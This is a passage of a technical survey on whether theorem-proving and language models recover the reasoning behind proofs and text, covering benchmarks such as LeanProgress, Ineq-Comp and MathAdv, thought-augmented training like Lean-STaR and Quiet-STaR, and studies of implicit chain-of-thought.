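Someone who has the idea of the proof that 8 divides n² − 1 for odd n can do more than write out its lines. Once they reach 4k(k + 1), they know only one small step remains. If they are told that m is also odd, they see at once that 64 divides (n² − 1)(m² − 1). They can also say why they factored the expression. Researchers have tested theorem-proving models for something like each of these abilities.

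### Knowing how much is left

In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to read a Lean proof state and predict how many tactics remain. To get training data, they ran an existing prover called ReProver, kept the shortest proof its search found for each theorem, and labeled every state in that proof with the number of steps left. Most of these proofs were one or two steps long, so they kept about 1% of the data from the shortest proofs and all of it from the longest. They tested the model on 8,820 states from theorems that were not in the training data.

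| Length of the proof | Exact count, from the state alone | Exact count, with the earlier tactics | Average error with the earlier tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 steps | 70.5% | 78.5% | 1.1 steps |
| 6–10 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 3.0 |
| 11–15 | 49.2% | 69.8% | 4.2 |
| 16–20 | 61.8% | 75.4% | 2.9 |
| 21 or more | 61.1% | 78.2% | 5.1 |
| All | 62.5% | 75.8% | 3.2 |

When given the earlier tactics, the model did as well on the longest proofs as on the shortest, which is odd if it estimates the number of remaining steps by working out the rest of the proof. A mathematician with a clear plan could tell that a proof was nearly finished, but would be unlikely to know that exactly 17 commands remained. The model has probably learned the usual patterns in ReProver's proofs, including long routine stretches. When it is wrong, it is off by 13 steps on average, as if it had matched the proof to the wrong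 familiar pattern.

In principle, the earlier tactics add no information about the shortest way to finish, which depends only on the current state. George and colleagues suggest that these tactics help by revealing the overall strategy, such as repeated use of logarithms. But the labels record the length of one program's proof, which need not be the shortest, and the program's earlier tactics indicate how it tends to continue.

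ReProver's search normally continues from the state whose tactics had the highest probability, and it proved 41.4% of a set of theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Giving the predicted count a weight of 20% in this choice raised the share to 45.2%, but choosing states by the count alone lowered it to 18.5%.

A likely reason is that every label came from a proof that succeeded. If a tactic discards the hypothesis that n is odd, it is no longer possible to prove that 8 divides n² − 1. But the state looks simpler than before, so a model that has never seen a dead end may predict a quick finish. Someone who had the idea of the proof would notice that a hypothesis it depends on was missing. Even a correct count of the remaining steps is weak evidence that a model has the idea, because a goal that splits into eight cases usually needs at least eight more steps, and a model can predict that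 without knowing what the steps are.

### Twice the variables, the same idea

Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, started from 75 fairly easy inequalities, each with a checked Lean proof. One states that for positive x and y,

(x + y)(1/x + 1/y) ≥ 4

This holds because the left side minus 4 equals (x − y)²/(xy), which cannot be negative. The researchers then copied the inequality with new variables and multiplied the two versions:

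(x + y)(1/x + 1/y)(a + b)(1/a + 1/b) ≥ 16

Anyone who has proved the first inequality can use it twice and multiply 4 by 4. In a second kind of variant, the researchers replaced variables with expressions such as their squares or square roots, so the old proof works after the same substitution.

The table averages the paper's results over its three groups of 25 problems. A model solves a problem if Lean accepts at least one of its attempts.

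| Model | Original, 32 attempts | Substituted, 32 attempts | Doubled, 32 attempts | Doubled, 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 66% | 42% | 47% | 67% |
| Kimina-Prover-7B | 50% | 36% | 19% | 43% |
| STP | 50% | 22% | 14% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 47% | 21% | 19% | 40% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 43% | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 34% | 8% | 5% | 9% |

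Even a prover that understood the doubled problems perfectly would do worse on them than on the originals, because it has to write two correct proofs in one attempt. If it solves the original in a share p of its attempts, and the two halves succeed or fail independently, it solves the doubled version in a share p². A problem that it solves once in 32 attempts would take about 1,000 attempts when doubled. So a prover that always split the problem should do about as well on doubled problems with 3,200 attempts as on the originals with 32.

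DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which its developers trained to break problems into parts, meets that standard, with 67% against 66%. Kimina and R1-Distill come close, while Goedel-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 fall far short. The substituted problems need only one proof, so the need for more than one can't explain why every model did much worse on them than on the originals.

Lean can accept a proof that doesn't use the idea, as three accepted proofs of the doubled inequality above show. Kimina proved that each half is at least 4 and then combined them. Goedel-Prover cleared the denominators of the whole expression and passed it to `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic that tries to derive an inequality by multiplying and adding known ones. R1-Distill, which writes out its reasoning first, explained that each half is at least 4 and that 4 × 4 = 16, but its Lean proof didn't use this reasoning and instead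 applied `nlinarith` to the whole expression, as Goedel-Prover had.

Zhao and colleagues also put the Lean proof of the original inequality in the prompt. They report that performance remained poor and conclude that the models' weakness lies in combining the parts, but the figures are more mixed. With 128 attempts, R1-Distill's average on doubled problems rose from 27% to 52%. It rose from 33% to 84% on problems based on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but fell from 19% to 16% on those based on the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Finding a proof of the parts therefore accounted for much of the difficulty in the first group and apparently none of it in the second. A prover that could reliably reuse a proof would have scored close to 100% in both.

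Training on combined problems helped Goedel-Prover with combinations of the problems it had trained on but did not teach it the general method. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 4,000 checked proofs of problems built from 25 of the original problems. With 128 attempts, its success rate rose from 1% to 43% on doubled versions of those 25 but fell from 19% to 12% on doubled versions of the other 50. Similarly, the two-hop models could chain facts about one group of people but not another.

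Newer provers that write out their reasoning are less sensitive to smaller changes. When *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) rewrote competition problems in logically equivalent forms, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's single-attempt success rate fell only from 58.9% to 56.0%.

### A reasonable idea that breaks in Lean

A prover can also have the idea of a proof and still fail to complete it. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, examined failed proofs of problems from advanced textbooks and found that many begin with a reasonable idea but then skip a case, use a tactic for linear arithmetic on a goal about divisibility, cite a library theorem that does not exist, or repeat a command that changes nothing. They illustrate these failures with examples but don't count them.

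Their benchmark also tests parts of the task separately. Some questions require only the answer to a problem, not a proof, and others require the model to choose from a list the theorem or concept most useful for a proof.

| Model | Proves the theorem in Lean | Gives the right answer | Picks the useful theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
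| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 before fine-tuning | 1.3% | 25.9% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 after fine-tuning | 9.1% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21.2% |

GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover proved the same share of theorems, but GPT-5.4 usually picked out the useful theorem, while Goedel-Prover did about as well as random guessing among five options. Fine-tuning made DeepSeek-Prover much better at proving theorems and worse at picking the useful one. Specialized provers may have become bad at answering questions in ordinary language, so these scores could understate their ability to identify useful theorems. The columns also cover different sets of problems, with only 81 in the second. Still, a model's success rate in Lean is a very weak indicator of whether it can identify the theorem a proof needs.

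Recognizing the right theorem in a list is easier than thinking of it. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 proved more theorems when Yuan and colleagues named the useful theorem in the prompt, so these models had lacked more than the skill to write Lean. Goedel-Prover did worse with the same hints.

For other problems, models could find the idea but struggled to write the proof. Codex, an agent running GPT-5.4 that can search Lean's library and read its error messages, proved 21 theorems that GPT-5.4 had failed to prove on its own. Most of the agents' successful proofs were short and introduced no intermediate results.

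Even a low error rate per token can make most long proofs fail. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a prover that predicted 96% of tokens correctly on unseen examples similar to its training data, yet none of its 218 complete proofs passed the checker. On a smaller set of problems, it got each number in a proof right about 79% of the time, and a proof contained about 15 numbers. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.79¹⁵, or about 3%. A model with this error rate could plan every proof correctly and still get nearly all of them wrong.

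MathAdv also includes 30 problems that experts reworded without changing the underlying mathematics. For six of these, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved the original but not the reworded version, and it never solved only the reworded version. For most other models the difference was one or two problems, which could be chance.

### Adding a thought before each tactic

If human proofs leave out the thinking behind each step, someone could write it in. In *Lean-STaR*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 do this for proofs in Mathlib. They gave it a proof state and the tactic the proof's author had used, and asked for short reasoning that leads from the goal to that tactic without naming it. In one example, the goal is to show that "n and a are not both nonzero" means the same as "n = 0 or a = 0". The author's tactic applies three rules of logic, and GPT-4 explains that denying an "and" gives an "or"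 of the two denials.

The researchers then trained a model to write a thought and then a tactic, given only the state. In their formula, the probability of a tactic is a sum over possible thoughts, just as the probability of the next word was a sum over an author's lines of thought. In a second stage, the model attempted theorems from the training set, and the researchers trained it further on the thoughts and tactics from the proofs Lean accepted.

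The better of two base models, when trained on tactics alone, solved 43.4% of miniF2F with 64 attempts per problem. miniF2F is a set of 244 competition and textbook problems. Adding thoughts and the second stage raised the score to 46.3%, or seven more problems. The results with 32 attempts help to separate the effects of these two additions.

| Training | Weaker base model | Stronger base model |
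|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 28.7% | 40.9% |
| Authors' tactics | 29.5% | 41.3% |
| Tactics, then its own checked proofs | 30.7% | 43.0% |
| Tactics, then GPT-4's thoughts | 32.8% | 43.4% |
| Tactics, thoughts, then its own checked proofs | 34.0% | 45.5% |

Training on checked proofs without any thoughts raised scores by 1.2 points in one model and 1.7 in the other. Adding thoughts to that training raised them by another 3.3 and 2.5 points. The gains from adding thoughts amount to only six to eight problems, but both models improved.

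Thoughts also make the output longer, so the model does more computation per attempt. Using that computation for more attempts without thoughts would not have worked better. The weaker model solved 30.7% of the problems in 8 attempts with thoughts, compared with 30.3% in 64 attempts without them. But with a single attempt, it solved 21.7% with thoughts and 20.9% without. If the thoughts recovered the reasoning behind the right step, the first attempt should have improved more. Lin and colleagues think that thoughts make the attempts more varied, which fits this pattern.

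Two other explanations remain. The words of a thought might help partly by giving the network more tokens to compute with, as dots did for DeepSeek V3. Training a model on thoughts of the same length attached to the wrong steps would test this. GPT-4 may also have passed on mathematical knowledge that the smaller models lacked. Having the small model write its own thoughts from the start would test whether this happened.

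GPT-4 wrote each thought knowing the answer, so a thought may justify a tactic without explaining how anyone would come up with it. For the proof that used Baire's theorem, a thought might say that each Uₙ is open and dense, so the theorem applies. The reader still wouldn't know why anyone defined Uₙ, which is what Gowers wants motivated proofs to explain. A model trained on such thoughts still has to produce the idea without the reasoning that leads to it, but in the thought instead of the tactic. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) has a language model write plans for whole proofs from the finished proofs, and tells it not to repeat them tactic by tactic. A plan has more room than a thought about one step to explain why the steps were chosen, but it may still leave out how anyone would find them, because the model has seen the finished proof.

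### Systems that reason at length

*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a system that mixes thinking and proving more thoroughly. Before each action, its model reasons privately for as long as the goal seems to require. The action consists of Lean tactics and comments in ordinary language. The model can't reread its private reasoning, but it can reread the comments, so they carry its plan from one step to the next. Aristotle produced checked solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

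Some of these solutions contain ideas that the problems don't suggest. Aristotle solved a question about functions f that satisfy a divisibility rule by defining the set of primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1, which it used in several intermediate results. In another solution, Aristotle's informal argument didn't distinguish sequences that always decrease from sequences that decrease at some point. Aristotle kept the main idea and fixed the error while writing the proof in Lean.

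The team forced Aristotle to write comments early in training. It later wrote them without being forced, and the team takes this as confirmation that the comments help. But Aristotle learns by imitating its own successful proofs, including their comments, so it could keep writing them even if they didn't help. The report's main text doesn't compare Aristotle with a version trained without comments or private reasoning.

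Aristotle's performance would be hard to attribute to the model's thoughts alone. Its largest model has over 200 billion parameters and guides a search over possible proof steps. Another part of the system drafts informal proofs and divides them into intermediate results for the search to prove. If a problem remains unsolved, the system retrains the model on its own attempts at that problem and tries again.

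AI systems have since moved from olympiad problems to research, including ten major problems that OpenAI solved in August 2026. These successes don't settle what a model learns from predicting the next step of human proofs. A model rewarded for proofs that a checker accepts no longer has to match the step an author chose, and it can find by trial and error what the human proofs left out. If it reasons in writing, it also doesn't have to find the idea in one forward pass. Some systems can revise a proof many times, like the prover in *h1* (2026), which uses Lean's feedback to correct its proof in each round.

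DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's results on MathAdv give a rough idea of how much each stage can add. Fine-tuning on proofs raised its success rate from 1.3% to 9.1%, reinforcement learning raised it to 11.3%, and search raised it to 16.6%. Imitating proofs therefore accounted for nearly half of the final rate. But the version with reinforcement learning did worst on the doubled inequalities, which suggests that neither imitation nor rewards for checked proofs had taught it to reuse an idea.

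## Putting the missing reasoning back into training

GPT-4's thoughts helped a Lean prover find a few more proofs. Researchers have also added thoughts to ordinary text, which can test how much reasoning a plain predictor recovers. They have a model write a thought before predicting the next words, then compare its predictions with and without the thought. If the thought helps, the model had not already done the equivalent reasoning in its forward pass.

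The test works because a thought the model writes from the text so far contains no new evidence about what comes next. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) points out that such thoughts wouldn't help a predictor that already assigned the best possible probabilities. If two models are otherwise trained the same way, any gain from thoughts must come from computation that the model without thoughts didn't do, or couldn't fit, in one forward pass.

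A negative result is much weaker evidence. Thoughts may fail to help because the model had already done the reasoning, because it writes poor thoughts, or because it can't use them.

### Thoughts as a hidden variable

With the thought z as a hidden variable, the probability of the next text x after the context c is the sum introduced at the start:

P(x | c) = Σ_z P(z | c) · P(x | z, c)

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁷² possible thoughts of just 16 tokens. Researchers instead estimate it from a few thoughts that the model samples from P(z | c). A small sample works badly when useful thoughts are rare. If one thought in 1,000 leads to the culprit in a detective story, eight samples will include no such thought about 99% of the time.

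Scoring each thought separately also understates how much thoughts help prediction. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two thoughts, and the right word has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.5, a loss of 0.69 nats, while averaging the two losses gives 1.20 nats. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, the expected gain measured one thought at a time can't exceed the gain from averaging the probabilities.

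### Quiet-STaR

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open language model, to generate several short thoughts in parallel after every token of web pages, mostly technical ones about mathematics. A small added network then sets how much weight the prediction made after a thought gets relative to the ordinary prediction. This mixing protects the model early in training, when its thoughts would only make its predictions worse. When the researchers left out the mixing, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts.

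Training then makes the useful thoughts more likely. The reward for a thought is

r(z) = S(z) − average S

where S(z) is the log probability of the next few tokens after thought z, and the average covers all the thoughts at that position. Scoring several tokens makes the reward depend less on the author's exact wording.

On average, the thoughts barely improved the model's predictions. The probabilities of most tokens hardly changed, while a small share of hard tokens became much more likely. The thoughts seemed to help most where the model had to recall something, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. We would expect this if only a few tokens in ordinary text need a derivation. But part of the pattern may be statistical. A token can look hard because the model happened to predict it badly, and then almost any change in the prediction tends to help.

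The model also got better at answering questions, without any training on them. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Training on more general web pages raised accuracy less, to 8.1% and 42.6%, probably because fewer of the tokens in those pages need thought.

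Some of the helpful thoughts look like reasoning, and others don't. On a page about magnesium nitride, the model started to write the equation for magnesium reacting with nitrogen, which helped it predict that the text would go on to describe heating the metal. Elsewhere, the next words were "trickiest for students", and the model's thought was only its own version of that phrase, "in some sense - to be the more difficult".

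### Thoughts written with hindsight

Useful reasoning is easier to write when you can see the text it leads to. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write out the background knowledge and reasoning behind passages from math web pages. It then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the passages together with these additions. Each version of TinyLlama had a budget of 8 billion training tokens, and all but one used the same 480 million tokens of original text.

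| Training text | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| More original pages, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Thoughts next to the passages they explain | 25.4% | 33.6% |

In the fourth row, the thoughts sat beside unrelated passages and so can't have helped the model understand them, yet they account for about 85% of the improvement on MATH and half of it on GSM8K. So the thoughts worked largely as extra training data from a stronger model. The rest of the gain seems to come from pairing each thought with its own passage. All these models wrote out their reasoning in the tests, so the scores don't measure what a model can do in a single forward pass.

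To do without the stronger model, the researchers had TinyLlama write its own thoughts after a short period of training on GPT-4o-mini's. For each passage it wrote four thoughts with the passage in view, and the researchers kept one, chosen at random with a probability proportional to

w = P(z | c) · P(x | z, c) / Q(z | x, c)

Here Q is the probability that the model writes this thought when it can see the passage. The weight discourages thoughts that merely copy the answer from the passage. Suppose the passage states that Maria's change is 8 dollars. One thought is "4 × 3 = 12 and 20 − 12 = 8", and another is just "it will be 8". Both make the passage likely, but the second gets a low weight because the model would seldom write it without seeing the answer and might write it often after seeing it.

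The researchers repeated this several times, each time using the latest model to write better thoughts and retraining from scratch on the same text. MATH scores rose for three rounds and beat those of a model trained without thoughts for the same number of tokens. That comparison equalizes training computation but doesn't count the computation used to write four thoughts per passage.

The loss on unseen math pages also fell from round to round, even when the model predicted them without any thoughts. Only the quality of the thoughts changed between these rounds, so better thoughts in training must have caused this improvement. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary text leaves out something a predictor can use but doesn't easily learn on its own. The evidence comes from one small model and a narrow range of text, and the researchers found signs that more training on math pages made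 the model worse at predicting general web pages.

### Rewards for thinking first

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) made next-token prediction a reasoning task with a right answer. The training started from a 14-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of thought. The model was given competition math problems with their solutions. Before each token that was hard for a smaller model to predict, it made eight attempts to work out the token by reasoning. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its prediction matched the text and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often the model predicted correctly on 200 problems it had not trained on.

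| Method | Uncertain tokens | More uncertain | Most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction, original model | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Thinking first, original model | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Thinking first, after the new training | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Before the training, thinking made the model's predictions much worse, and none of the seven prompts tested got it above 6%. The model could reason well about math problems, but predicting the next fragment of text is a different task.

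After the training, thinking beat direct prediction by 3 to 4 points, about the same gain as moving to a direct predictor with 32 billion parameters. This improvement takes a lot of computation, since the model could use up to 8,192 tokens of thought to predict one token. Some of the gain may also come from practice on this kind of text. A fair test would compare the model with the same model after ordinary training on the same problems. Dong and colleagues trained such a model, but they report how well it solved problems, where its score fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, and not how well it predicted tokens.

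Hatamizadeh and colleagues reward each thought by how much it raises the log probability of the next token:

r = ln P(x | z, c) − ln P̄(x | c)

P̄ is the prediction a slightly older copy of the model makes without thinking. The method can reward a thought even if it doesn't make the right token the most likely one, and it needs no separate model to select hard tokens. It also worked on models that had not yet learned to write long chains of thought.

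They compared rewarded thinking with ordinary training using the same amount of computation, which was enough for 170 million tokens with rewarded thinking or 6 billion with ordinary training. The starting model, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 34.2% on math and science tests. Ordinary training raised the average to 38.0%, and rewarded thinking raised it to 43.4%. In another test with equal computation, rewarded thinking scored 42.9% and Dong and colleagues' method scored 35.7%.

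So the extra computation helped more when it was used for thoughts than for more text. But these are scores on test questions, where practice in writing out reasoning is useful in itself, and they don't measure how much better the model predicts ordinary pages. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the method raised the average score from 42.8% to 61.3%. After both versions had the same further training in reasoning, the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, so most of the early lead was in abilities that the later training would have taught anyway.

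More recent designs predict longer stretches of text, where the content matters more than the choice of any one word. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) rewards reasoning that anticipates the next segment of a document. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) combines the two approaches by first training a model on pretraining text with thoughts inserted by a teacher model, then rewarding the model for its own thoughts. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) uses internal states instead of words as thoughts, and trains each one to predict one of the tokens ahead.

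### Extra computation or the author's reasoning

As with the Lean prover, better predictions might come from the extra computation that a written thought allows, whatever the thought is about. Zelikman and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment in which each thought was a single "pause" token with no content. Pauses raised a model's CommonsenseQA score only from 26.9% to 28.8% and made it worse at GSM8K. This suggests that the words in a thought matter, but the two experiments differed in other ways, and filler tokens help some newer models.

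The length of the thoughts also matters. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited thoughts to 64 tokens, their model averaged 11.5%, far below its score before the training. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it averaged 42.2%. Models probably need room to carry out a derivation, though this one may also have learned from the short limit to stop before finishing its answers.

A thought's content can help even if it doesn't resemble what the author was thinking. Whoever wrote the sentence about Maria may have multiplied and subtracted, or counted up from 12 to 20. Both methods give "8", so no number of pages that print only the "8" can show which one the writer used.

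Thoughts that help prediction can also be about something the author never considered. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the model is given a page on the length of vectors, up to the words "go over some". It generates a thought that lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible next words, describes what educational pages usually offer after the formulas, and discusses the formatting of the headings. This reasoning is sensible for guessing how the page continues, but the page's author already knew what came next and didn't need it.

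### Taking the written steps away

If writing out thoughts improves a model's predictions, the model might learn to do the same reasoning without writing it out. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model with written thoughts, then gradually removes them until the model predicts the next token directly.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, tested this idea on multiplication, where the steps are known. Their model first learned to write the partial products before the answer. For 12 times 34, it wrote 48 and 360, then 408, with the digits of each number reversed. They then deleted the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and kept training the model until it went straight from the question to the answer. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and about 808,000 training problems of each size.

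| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes all the steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers directly from the start | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The last two rows describe the same network doing the same task, so the network had enough layers for it. Training on answers alone failed to teach it the method, as it did with the path-star graphs. The failures with direct multiplication that Dziri and colleagues reported may therefore be due more to training on bare answers than to limits on what a transformer can compute. The model still doesn't work out the whole product in one forward pass, because the answer to a 9 × 9 problem has up to 18 digits, each digit takes its own pass, and later digits can build on earlier ones. With 11-digit numbers, the model failed when all the steps were removed.

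The model also did worse when the researchers removed steps twice as fast, or from the end instead of the beginning. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) had earlier trained a network to imitate the internal states of a model that writes its steps. The network solved 97% of four-digit problems but only 10% of five-digit ones.

The gains were smaller on word problems, where the steps vary more. Mistral 7B solved 38% of GSM8K with ordinary direct training, 51% after training that gradually removed the steps, and 68% when it wrote the steps out. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, solved 28%, 31% and 74%.

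Gradual removal resembles the way people compile a skill. Pretraining text contains some of the same material, since beginners' textbooks spell out calculations that advanced ones skip. But as with longer chains of facts, models are usually trained on it in no particular order.

### Which steps survive inside the network

A model that has learned to answer without writing its steps may no longer take those steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* examines a related method called CODI, which trains one network both to write its steps and to take six internal steps without text. When the network works without text, training pushes its state just before the answer to match the state it reaches after writing its steps.

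The task is to multiply a number by the next input, add 1, keep the remainder after division by 50, and repeat. With two or three rounds, the researchers could read every intermediate result from the internal steps. When they blocked the answer from using these steps in two-round problems, accuracy fell to 3.8%, so the model was relying on them. With four or more rounds, the researchers could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results.

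This can work because some inputs erase information about earlier ones. If two inputs in a row are 10 and 5, the result is always 6, whatever the number was before. Starting from s, the first round gives 10s + 1 and the second gives 50s + 6, and 50s leaves no remainder. Many other inputs erase part of the earlier information, so a model that tracks only the last rounds will often be right. This advantage disappears when the divisor is prime, because multiplying by anything other than zero then keeps different remainders different. With prime divisors, accuracy dropped and the intermediate results largely disappeared. The model had learned a compressed method that suited its training problems, but its answer is a sound derivation only when the early inputs don't affect the result, and is otherwise a guess.

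Other models hardly depend on their internal steps. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two methods, Coconut and CODI. Coconut gradually replaces written steps with internal states that the network feeds back to itself. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) tested a Coconut model on 500 questions that require following a chain of links. The model got only 17 of them (3.4%) right with the internal steps and wrong without them. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) cites similar findings for Coconut and CODI, especially on logic problems, but reports that a model trained with the paper's own method loses accuracy when the researchers blank out its internal thoughts.

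Depth may be part of the reason. In Coconut networks with two or four layers, trained from scratch, the internal steps moved along the chain one link at a time. In networks with eight or twelve layers, the final answer appeared early and the links in between did not. The deeper networks may have followed the whole chain in a single forward pass or used a cue that made the chain unnecessary.
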